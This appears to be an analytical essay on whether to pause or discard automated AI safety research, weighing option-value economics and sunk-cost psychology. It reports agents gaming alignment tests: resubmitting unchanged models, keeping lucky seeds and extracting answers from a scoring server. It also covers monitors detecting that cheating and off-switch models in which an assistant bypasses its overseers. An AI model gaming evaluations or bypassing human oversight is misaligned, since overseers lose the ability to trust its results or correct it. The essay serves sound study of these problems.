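Chen and colleagues made the tests harder to game. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents each worked for up to 48 hours on one of ten alignment failures, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy. Before training a model, an agent had to write a description of its method that it could not change later, and a monitor compared the description with the code. The agents never saw the test questions, and for each failure the researchers kept one test secret.

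The agents closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. Reward hacking means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. Chen and colleagues found that the methods also worked on the secret tests and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favors the agents because the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

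In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same auditing tool that produced these scores. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that such audits are only proxies for real-world misbehavior, and that the accepted methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured.

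After the main runs, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcripts and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score. None of the 39 became a method that the study reports. A monitor may share the blind spots of agents running on the same model, but Anthropic thinks this one caught most of the cheating because the agents still tended to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning.

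People can miss this kind of cheating even when they know the project well. In one of Arcadia Impact's runs, an agent submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row to exploit noise in the score, yet a researcher on the run reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. The team discovered the cheating by copying the agent's conversation partway through the run and asking the copy what its goal was.

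Halting or rolling back would have done little about most of the flaws in these studies.

| Flaw | Who found it | Would a halt or rollback have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the tests gave away answers | Anthropic's researchers, after agents had exploited them | No. The earliest checkpoint contained the same tests. |
| Agents kept the luckiest random seeds | Anthropic's researchers | A halt would have prevented more such scores, but someone had to discard the existing ones. |
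| Agents extracted hidden answers from the scoring server | Anthropic's researchers | Only until work resumed, unless someone changed the server. |
| A method did not help a production model | Anthropic's researchers, by trying it | It was not needed, because the method was still on trial. |
| Agents resubmitted unchanged models | A Claude monitor, after the runs | Discarding the scores was enough. |
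| Training weakened instruction-following | Chen and colleagues, by comparing ten results | A rollback to the untrained model would have removed the damage, but no alarm called for one. |

During the blog-post run, Arcadia Impact's researchers asked the agents to try new things, changed how the judge weighted its scores and supplied a better draft. Each time the agents went back to resubmitting, because their original instructions were to raise the score. Shutting them down would have stopped the resubmissions, but judging by the rerun, new agents with the same task would have started resubmitting again.

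### Starting from research that people can check

In April 2025, a year before Bowkis and colleagues wrote, Carlsmith proposed that developers first automate the research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then use it to find better ways of evaluating other research. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. Carlsmith expects that agents could run a huge number of such experiments, and that this would help people evaluate conceptual research too.

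Anthropic's two studies support the first half of this plan. Agents made fast progress when they had a score to guide them, and researchers could detect much of the gaming and test the methods on new tasks. The second half depends on whether evaluation methods that work on questions with known answers also work on questions whose answers are unknown. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can measure this directly, since people cannot tell whether an answer to such a question is right.

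Carlsmith accepts part of this. He thinks any safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, is partly conceptual, because someone must combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. A company can also repeat a failed training run, but it may get no second chance after relying on a mistaken safety case. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that they cannot test. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about the judgments that remain even when most of the work is experimental.

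Irving, Korbak and Hilton's earlier essay, *Automation collapse*, explains why experiments leave people with much of the work of showing that a system is safe. (Irving also co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues.) If an AI invents a new training method and people accept it because the resulting models pass their tests, they are relying on the claim that the tests would catch an unsafe model. People have to defend that claim, given what the AI was free to do and how hard it optimized for the tests. They would need the same kind of argument for a training method they had written themselves, and in this sense the AI-written method "collapses" into a human-written one.

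For example, the instruction-following check used 200 prompts, so a pass ruled out a large loss of ability but did not show that a method had left the model's abilities intact. Recognizing this required reasoning about the test, which running more agents against it would not have provided.

People can instead examine the training method itself and the AI's reasons for thinking it safe. They then depend less on the tests, but they return to the original problem that reviewers may be unable to follow the research. Irving, Korbak and Hilton think automation could make progress much faster, and they do not oppose it. They want developers to write the safety case before launching such a program, and to ask whether a simpler scheme that leaves the agents fewer choices would work as well.

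Reviewers may therefore make better use of a pause by examining the tests than by reading the backlog. If a faulty test has let 300 wrong results through, a reviewer can repair it and have software retest all 300. Reading them at 50 a week would take six weeks, and the unrepaired test would still pass the next wrong result.

### Machine-checked proofs

Formal mathematics is an exception, because a computer can check a proof that no person has followed. On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies precise limits on how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier 2026) explains that he released only source code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, without a paper. The code runs to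 17 million lines, which would take a person about 24 working years to read at ten seconds per line.

Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on November 21. (Mathlib is a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same output. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. On November 25, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation.

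Nobody has to understand this proof to know that it is correct, because Lean checks every step. Lean rejects any step that does not follow, even if the step would convince a human reviewer or the agents that wrote the proof all missed the error.

People still have to judge whether the proof establishes the right statement. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, describes three ways a formal statement can differ from what its author meant. Its conditions may be impossible to satisfy, so that anything follows from them. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. The statement may also have too many conditions and prove less than the mathematician claims, or too few and prove something that is not true of the object the mathematician had in mind.

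This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory and in Lean had examined it carefully. Two independent tools also confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. If agents write the statement as well as the proof, people have to examine the statement from scratch. A mistake in a definition can also be older than every proof that uses it, so rechecking those proofs will never reveal it.

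Most AI research makes claims that nobody can prove in this way. Only an experiment can show whether removing near-duplicate documents from the training data improves a model's reasoning. There is also no accepted formal definition of what it means for a model to be honest. But when a company can specify exactly what a piece of code must do, it can require agents to supply a machine-checked proof along with the code. Reviewers then need to read only the specification, which leaves them more time for results that no proof can cover.

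## When stopping is worth its cost

A halt delays research and may reveal nothing. Whether to order one depends on what people would do with what they learned. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Suppose a research program has a 0.9 probability of being sound and a 0.1 probability of being flawed. If it is sound, completing it gains the company 100. If it is flawed, completing it loses 1,000, perhaps because the company relies on bad safety research and releases a dangerous model. Continuing without knowing whether the program is sound is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10 on average, and abandoning it is worth 0.

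The company can also pause, look for a flaw, and abandon the program only if it finds one. Suppose the pause costs 10, exposes a fraction *d* of flaws and never raises a false alarm. Its value is then

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × (1 − *d*) × 1,000 − 10 = 100*d* − 20.

The pause is worthwhile only if *d*, the share of flaws it exposes, exceeds 0.2. A pause that exposes half of all flaws is worth 30, so even a mediocre check makes it worth continuing a program that the company should otherwise abandon. If the pause exposes none, the company has lost 10 and faces the same choice as before.

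False alarms reduce the value of the pause. If the check also rejects a fraction *f* of sound programs, the pause is worth 100*d* − 90*f* − 20. If the check catches half of the flawed programs and wrongly rejects a tenth of the sound ones, the pause is worth 21.

The table shows how the answer changes with the chance of a flaw, again without false alarms.

| Chance of a flaw | Value of continuing blindly | Share of flaws the pause must expose |
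|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | No pause at this price pays |
| 2% | 78 | More than 50% |
| 5% | 45 | More than 20% |
| 10% | −10 | More than 20% |
| 20% | −120 | More than 65% |
| 50% | −450 | More than 92% |

Pausing to check for flaws is easiest to justify when the choice between continuing and abandoning the program is close. Checking seldom reveals anything when flaws are rare, and if they are common, the company should abandon the program unless the check is good enough to make continuing safe.

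### Decisions that cannot be undone

The loss is 1,000 only if nobody can repair the damage. If a later rollback could limit the loss to 50, continuing without review would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85. Even a pause that exposed every flaw would be worth only 80. In that case, the company should keep working and rely on its checkpoints.

The economic theory of such choices began with environmental decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) examined choices such as whether to develop a wild area when nobody knows how much people will later value it. People who preserve a valley can still build a dam if they learn that few care about the valley, but people who build the dam first cannot undo it if they learn that the valley was precious. Irreversible development should therefore proceed more slowly than a comparison of average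 costs and benefits would suggest. This holds even for people who do not mind risk, because preservation has the added value of letting them act on what they learn later.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same idea to business in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their best-known example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will change to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, the expected sales are worth $2,200, so building now yields an expected profit of $600.

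The firm can instead wait a year and build only if the price rises. It then has a 50% chance of a profit of $3,300 − $1,600 = $1,700 a year from now, which is worth $773 today. Building at once has an expected profit of $600, but it is still a mistake because the firm gives up the option to wait, which is worth $773. Similarly, a positive expected value is not enough to justify releasing a model if the company cannot take it back and will soon know more about it.

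### Funding research in stages

People often have to continue a research project to learn whether it is any good. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) models a project with many stages. The funder pays for each stage in turn, receives the benefit only at the end, and can stop at any point. Each stage reveals a little more about how large the benefit will be.

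Let *C* be the expected cost of finishing, *μ* the current estimate of the final benefit, and *σ* the standard deviation of that estimate, a measure of how uncertain it is. Roberts and Weitzman assume that the benefit follows a normal distribution and that *σ* shrinks in proportion to *C* as the work proceeds. The best rule is then to continue if and only if

*C* ≤ E[*Y* | *Y* ≥ *μ*], where *Y* is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*.

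The rule uses a bell curve centered on zero and as wide as the remaining uncertainty. It says to continue as long as the average of the part of the curve above the current estimate is at least the remaining cost. Money already spent is not part of the rule.

If finishing costs 100, the rule gives these cutoffs.

| Uncertainty about the benefit (*σ*) | Lowest expected benefit that justifies continuing |
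|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 79 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 125 | 0 |
| 200 | −104 |

Funders who are certain how a project will turn out need only check that its benefit covers its cost. But when the outcome is very uncertain, they should continue even if they expect the finished project to do harm, because they can stop if the results stay bad and collect the benefit if the project turns out well. Roberts and Weitzman give the example of oil exploration, where a cheap seismic test can be worth buying even if drilling is expected to lose money.

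The right to stop can be valuable even when a project is expected only to break even. If the expected benefit, the remaining cost and *σ* are all 100, a funder who must commit to the whole project expects to gain nothing, but the project is worth about 22 to a funder who can review it continuously.

This is consistent with Arrow and Fisher, even though uncertainty is a reason to hold back from building a dam and to go ahead with a research project. In both cases, people should choose the step that teaches them something and still lets them back out. For the dam, that step is waiting, and for the research project it is often the next experiment.

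The argument for continuing assumes that a project can do no harm before it is finished. Roberts and Weitzman point out that a funder would never end up with a negative final benefit, because it would stop the project first. The assumption fails for an automated research program if other agents use its results within a day or if its own agents can reach outside systems. Quarantine brings the program closer to meeting the assumption.

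The model also assumes that funders know in advance how much uncertainty each stage will remove, and that small amounts of information change their estimates only slightly. It does not cover sudden breakthroughs or setbacks, such as the discovery that a test's answers have leaked.

Funders who can choose the order of the stages should start with those that remove the most uncertainty for their cost. In the hypothetical case of the faulty filter, a company should check for leaked answers before it trains a large model on the filtered data.

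### When waiting also closes options

Pausing can close off some options, although the discussion so far has assumed that it doesn't. A company that waits may lose its lead over rivals for good, and patients may die before a treatment arrives.

Roberts and Weitzman also consider a project whose benefit the funder can take at any time, so that further research only provides information. The funder can launch, abandon or keep investigating, and both launching and abandoning are final. The rule now has two cutoffs, *b* and −*b*. The funder should launch when *μ* rises above *b*, abandon when it falls below −*b*, and investigate in between. The cutoff satisfies

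*C* = E[*Y* | *Y* ≥ *b*] × P(*Y* ≥ *b*) / (1 − 2P(*Y* ≥ *b*)),

where *C* is now the cost of removing all the uncertainty. If *C* and *σ* are both 100, the funder should investigate while the expected benefit lies between about −47 and 47. If *C* falls to 10, the range widens to about −172 to 172.

The cutoffs are symmetric, so neither launching nor abandoning is the safe default. When the two look equally good, the funder should always seek more information, however much it costs. But the range between the cutoffs becomes very narrow when information is expensive.

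A rival can change the result of the first example. Suppose a careless competitor is close behind and will do harm worth 200 if it finishes first. Abandoning the program is now worth −200, so continuing blindly, at −10, is better than abandoning. Suppose also that a pause gives the competitor a 20% chance of overtaking. If the company keeps its lead, its position is worth 80*d* − 10 before the cost of the pause, because finding a flaw avoids a loss of 1,000 but lets the competitor win. The pause is therefore worth

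0.8 × (80*d* − 10) − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 64*d* − 58.

This is better than −10 only if *d* exceeds 0.75, compared with 0.2 before. If the competitor would take the company's gain but do no harm, the threshold would be only 0.225. The harm the competitor would do therefore matters much more here than the chance of being overtaken. People who agree about that chance can still disagree about pausing because they trust the competitor to different degrees.

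Governments face a similar choice about when to regulate AI. *Radical Optionality* points out that regulating too early may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules, while a government that waits too long may no longer be able to regulate AI effectively. It recommends that governments start now to build the capacity to govern AI. A company can likewise build a reliable way to halt its agents before deciding when to use it.

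### The off-switch game

These calculations assume that the program stops when people tell it to. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an AI system would have a reason to let people switch it off. In their model, a robot can take an action whose value to a human is *U*. Its objective is to maximize *U*, but it is uncertain what *U* is. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

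Suppose the human knows *U* and always chooses correctly. Waiting then yields *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when it is negative. Without the human, the robot would have to choose between acting and switching itself off, based on the average value of *U*. The gain from waiting is

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

This is also the value of the human's power to stop the robot. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action might be either good or bad. In the first example, *U* is 100 with a probability of 0.9 and −1,000 with a probability of 0.1. The formula gives 90 − 0 = 90, which is the value of a free pause that exposes every flaw.

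The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it expects *U* to be 50 with a standard deviation of 100, waiting gains it about 20. With a standard deviation of 20, waiting gains it only about 0.04, so even a small chance of human error would give it a reason to bypass the human.

Human error reduces the gain in every case. In the first example, if the human stops a fraction *d* of flawed programs and a fraction *f* of sound ones, the power to stop is worth 100*d* − 90*f* − 10. With *d* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.1, it is worth 31. If the human decides by flipping a coin, both fractions are 0.5 and the power is worth −5, so the robot would do better to switch itself off.

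When *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues obtain

Δ = *σ*² × E[π′(*U*)] − |*μ*| × P(correction).

Here Δ is the gain from waiting, and π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. Its slope, π′(*U*), measures how much more likely the human is to approve a better action. A correction occurs when the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss those corrections would cause if they were random. If the human is no more likely to approve good actions than bad ones, the first term is zero and the robot gains nothing by waiting.

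Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the toddler could not tell when the car was driving badly. Overseers who cannot follow the research are better able than the toddler to decide when to stop it only if they have signs that distinguish sound programs from flawed ones.

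Designers could make a robot more willing to wait by making it less certain about what people want. But a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies chooses worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) studies a more general form of the game, in which the action's value is random and only the human sees it.

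The game assumes that the robot already aims for what is best for the human, so the result gives no assurance about an agent with other goals. It also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

### When people and agents know different things

The original off-switch game gives the human all the relevant information, but in automated research the agents usually know more about the experiments than the human does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see only part of the situation. It still assumes that the human and the AI want the same outcome and that the human reasons perfectly.

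In the main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant does not. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and it knows which one. The four combinations of operating system version and code version are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0.

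| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant cannot say which code it has. If it always asks first, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. A perfectly helpful assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person half of the time here.

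A person who knows the assistant's policy can also infer from a request that the code is the new kind, which they couldn't do if the assistant asked about everything.

Garber and colleagues prove that if either the human or the assistant knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision without loss. The assistant can therefore always defer in the first case and never needs to in the second. When neither side knows everything the other knows, more information can never make the best joint result worse, but it can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating system versions, telling the human the full version number instead of its first digit raises the average result from 1 to 4/3. With this change, the assistant goes from asking about both kinds of code to running one of them without asking.

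Better communication can also make the assistant defer less. If it can report everything it has observed, it can always defer. But if it can send only a limited number of messages, allowing it one more can change its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

Giving people more information can make the outcome worse if they do not consider why the assistant is asking. In that case, the assistant could have a reason to keep them less informed.

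In automated research, agents produce far more than they can pass on to their overseers, so the case with limited communication is the realistic one. Taken literally, the model implies that agents should bypass overseers who know less than they do. But this depends on agents and overseers wanting the same thing, and doubt about that is a main reason for having an off switch. Garber and colleagues add that the model's payoff may leave out some of what people care about. The game also lasts only one round and has no penalty for asking the overseer, and it is unclear how often their examples resemble real situations.

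A company should not judge its agents' obedience by how often they ask for approval. An agent may ask less often because it and its overseers have divided decisions well between them, or because it has begun to disregard their views.

### Economic models of when to slow down

Economists have applied similar reasoning to AI as a whole. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may also cause a disaster, with society learning about the danger over time. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. Unregulated companies adopt it inefficiently because they do not bear all of the damage. Applying one rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough to correct this.

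If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. The formula in the online appendix by Acemoglu and Lensman helps explain this. Once the new technology is far more productive than the old one, a sector should adopt it only if the potential damage is less than

1 + (*ρ* − *g*)/*h*

times the benefit. Here *ρ* is the rate at which society discounts the future, *g* is the technology's growth rate, and *h* is the expected yearly rate of disasters that leave the sector unable to go back. With *ρ* at 5%, *g* at 2% and *h* at 1%, the sector can accept damage of up to four times the benefit. If *g* rises to 4%, it can accept only twice the benefit, because a later disaster would involve a more powerful technology. As time passes without a disaster, *h* falls and riskier sectors can adopt.

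A company could introduce research agents in the same way, starting with work where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. But success there is weak evidence of how the agents would perform in safety research if the errors in safety research are different.

The case for restricting a technology in advance also depends on whether anyone can pay for the damage afterward. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that rules applied after harm occurs, especially legal liability, work better than advance restrictions in many situations. But liability deters a company much less when the possible damage exceeds its assets, and a catastrophe caused by AI could leave nobody to sue.

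In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches conclusions more favorable to speed. He considers when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if only the interests of people alive today count. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without it and 1,400 years if the launch succeeds, because the AI would cure aging and disease. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

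People can also wait while researchers make the launch safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *k* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's assumptions imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀).

At that point, waiting a little longer would lose as many expected years of life to ordinary deaths as it would save by making the launch safer. The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the formula gives the risk at launch.

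| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. The longest waits come in between.

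Bostrom then supposes that safety research speeds up once developers have a system ready to launch, because they can study that system directly. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for five years after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years. He recommends moving quickly until such a system exists and then being prepared to pause before fully deploying it.

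He also adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. The best plan is then to decide when to launch based on the results instead of setting a fixed date. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off in both, because they wait longer when a system fails and launch sooner when it passes.

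This result depends heavily on counting only people alive today. Suppose the goal is instead humanity's survival, and the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1%. Replacing the death rates in the formula with this figure, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 0.001/(*k* + 0.001). If safety improves by 10% a year, that threshold is about 0.9%. Starting from a 20% risk, reaching it takes 29 years instead of eight months.

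Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs the risk of launching AGI against the dangers that build up while people wait. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and notes that people who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

Bostrom says that his models do not support any particular policy on their own. Nobody controls the timing of AI, and a badly designed pause could push development into secret projects, become a permanent ban, or end in a sudden jump if computing power keeps growing during it. He considers it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead for safety work, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. Häggström's *Full Speed Ahead* reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which Häggström finds abhorrent in present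 circumstances.

### What nobody can estimate

For an actual research program, nobody knows most of the numbers these models require. There is no record of comparable programs to use in estimating the chance of a serious flaw. The possible loss ranges from a wasted training run to a catastrophe, and the harm from delay depends on what rivals would do with the time. Planted errors give only a rough estimate of *d*. Nobody can measure *k*, the rate in Bostrom's model at which safety research reduces the risk of a future system.

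These gaps are large enough to reverse the decision. In the first example, if the loss from a flaw were 200 instead of 1,000, the company should continue unless a pause would expose more than half of all flaws. If the loss were 10,000, the company should abandon the program unless a pause would expose more than 92% of them. A very large possible loss therefore supports stopping until people have a much better way to find flaws, rather than pausing briefly and then continuing as before.

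Some conclusions hold for any plausible numbers. The information gained from a pause cannot justify it unless some possible finding would change what the company does next. Six weeks spent improving security, as in Anthropic's delay to pretraining, may still be worthwhile, but the security improvements then have to justify the delay. If a company can pause only once, it should pause just before a step it cannot reverse, such as releasing a model's weights, rather than before an experiment it can roll back. Whenever it pauses, it should start with the tests that require the fewest resources and could change its decision.

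The company also has to act on what it finds. In the first example, suppose a pause exposes 60% of flaws, but managers who learn of a flaw abandon the program only 30% of the time. The effective value of *d* is then 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, below the required 0.2, so the pause loses money even though the reviewers did their job well.

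## Why organizations keep research they should discard

Managers who learn that a line of research is flawed may keep it anyway. One form of this is what psychologists call escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put into it. A closely related tendency is the sunk-cost effect, in which people are more likely to continue something after spending money, effort or time on it. Experiments have found both, though some of the best-known results have been hard to replicate.

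### The classic experiments

In 1976, the organizational psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to play a financial executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development, while others learned that someone else had already chosen. Staw then showed them five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either better or worse than the other, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek report in *Escalation Bias* (1993) that students who had made the first choice gave that division 64.8% of the new money if it had done badly and 46.0% if it had done well. The effect was weaker among students who had not made the first choice.

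Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar could not detect. With the project 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the money to finish. In another version, the company had spent nothing, and an employee suggested using its last $1 million to build such a plane. Of 60 students, 10 agreed. In a follow-up, students whose company had already invested put the plane's chance of success at 41% on average, compared with 34% for students whose company had not.

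The students may have had a sensible reason for answering differently. In the first project, spending another $1 million would get them a $10 million plane, but in the second it would get them only a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer repeated the second question with a budget of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed, but this version raised the price of the plane as well as its quality.

Their field study avoids this problem. They randomly gave some buyers of a $15 theater season ticket a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the difference was no longer significant over the last five plays.

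### What later studies support

Sleesman and colleagues (2012) reviewed more than 160 studies in a meta-analysis and found strong evidence that people escalate their commitment to a failing project more when they have already spent more money or time on it. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 98 estimates and also found clear evidence of a sunk-cost effect. Its size depended on whether people were deciding to use something they had paid for or to keep funding a project. Familiarity with economic decisions did not reliably protect people from the effect. Arkes and Blumer likewise found that students who had taken economics courses were no less susceptible to it.

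Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have been less successful. Armstrong and colleagues ran seven versions about advertising and product design, and in five of them people reinvested slightly less after bad results than after good ones. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers used Staw's text with a sample 50% larger than his. They reported in Economics and Business Review (2021) that people gave more money to the more successful division, whether or not they had made the first choice themselves. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) found that people reacted differently to bad news when they had made the original investment and the news meant a financial loss.

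Past spending influences many decisions, but it is much less certain that people put extra money into a failing project because they chose it themselves. Armstrong and colleagues argue that Staw's experiment could not show that any student had decided badly, because the students lacked the information to work out which division would earn more.

### Drug companies and venture investors

*Vicarious Entrapment* gives the Long Island Lighting Company as an example of expensive persistence. The company planned a nuclear power plant for $70 million and spent over $6 billion on it, but the plant never operated commercially. A single case cannot show why people continued, because each additional payment may have looked reasonable when they made it.

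Comparisons between companies are more informative. Guedj and Scharfstein studied cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Young companies that had never brought a drug to market were more likely than established ones to move a drug from phase 1 to phase 2 trials, but their drugs did worse in phase 2. The gap was larger among young companies with plenty of cash. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers were reluctant to give up their only promising drug. A company with many projects can drop one without risking its survival.

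Venture capital firms fund companies in rounds, partly so that they can stop if a company does badly. Guler (2007) found that American firms became less likely to end an investment as the rounds accumulated, even when expected returns were falling. Guler attributed this partly to politics within the firms and to their relationships with other investors. An AI company that reviews its research in stages could have the same problem, because its reviewers also have colleagues and partners who want the work to continue.

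### Good reasons to continue

Continuing an expensive project is sometimes the right decision. Suppose a project costs $10 million and is expected to bring in $3 million. No company should start it. But a company that has already spent $9 million should finish, because it would spend only $1 million more to bring in an expected $3 million. If the expected benefit falls to $500,000, it should stop. The $9 million matters to the decision only because it reduced the cost of finishing.

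A failed project may also have taught people something useful. In the invented case of the faulty filter, the company should remove the filter but keep the knowledge that copies of a web page can leak test answers. But people can easily use "we learned a lot" as an excuse to keep anything, so a stricter test is to ask which future decision the knowledge would change and whether a short note would preserve it.

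Continuing a project can also be good for a manager but bad for the company. Suppose spending another 10 units would give a failing project a 10% chance of earning 50. The company would lose 5 on average by continuing. The manager will certainly be blamed for stopping, but has a 10% chance of escaping blame by continuing, and the company pays the 10. Teaching this manager about sunk costs would not help, because the manager is not reasoning badly. The company would have to stop punishing people for ending projects.

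### When AI produced the work

Arkes and Blumer think people continue failing projects mainly to avoid appearing wasteful. Throwing out a result that AI agents produced over a weekend looks less wasteful than throwing out a colleague's three years of work, so the agents' work should be easier to drop in this respect.

But the company may have spent far more on what it built with the result. If it used a cheap finding to design a $100 million training run, managers will think about the $100 million. In another of Arkes and Blumer's experiments, students imagined that they owned a printing company and could buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. When they had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77% would buy it, but only 53% would when they had spent that money on a press of their own, even though the competitor's was 50% faster and cost half as much to run. Managers who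 have just paid for a large model may similarly resist training a better replacement.

Agents can also build on a result before anyone questions it. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get new plants under construction before opponents noticed, because nobody would stop the work once "a million tons of steel and concrete" were in the ground. An automated research program can become similarly hard to stop without anyone planning it. In the earlier calculation, a 1% rate of bad results put 72% of the work in doubt by the fourth generation. By then the company may have products based on that work and customers who rely on them.

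Rivals and investors add to the pressure to keep research, because a company that discards a model may lose its lead, and announcing the decision may lower its share price. Both are future losses, so it is reasonable to consider them, but someone who wants to continue for other reasons can easily use them as arguments. One safeguard is to estimate each loss before anyone knows which project is in trouble.

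Managers who cannot follow the research can count the results they would lose by discarding it, but they may not know which results matter, and the harm from keeping a hidden error is uncertain. In the earlier example, continuing blindly with a program that had a 90% chance of being sound was worth −10. Students who had already invested in the plane rated its chance of success seven percentage points higher than the others did. If managers overestimated by the same amount and put the program's chance at 97%, they would value continuing at 67.

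### Whether language models escalate too

A company could ask a language model whether to end a project. Language models have no careers to protect, but they learned from human writing and might have picked up the human habit of continuing projects that should end.

The results depend heavily on the setting. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on a version of Staw's task. After bad results, the model gave the original division only $4.65 million of the $20 million if it had made the first choice itself, and $5.18 million if it had not. In 500 trials as an adviser, it never supported an executive's plan to reinvest in the failing division.

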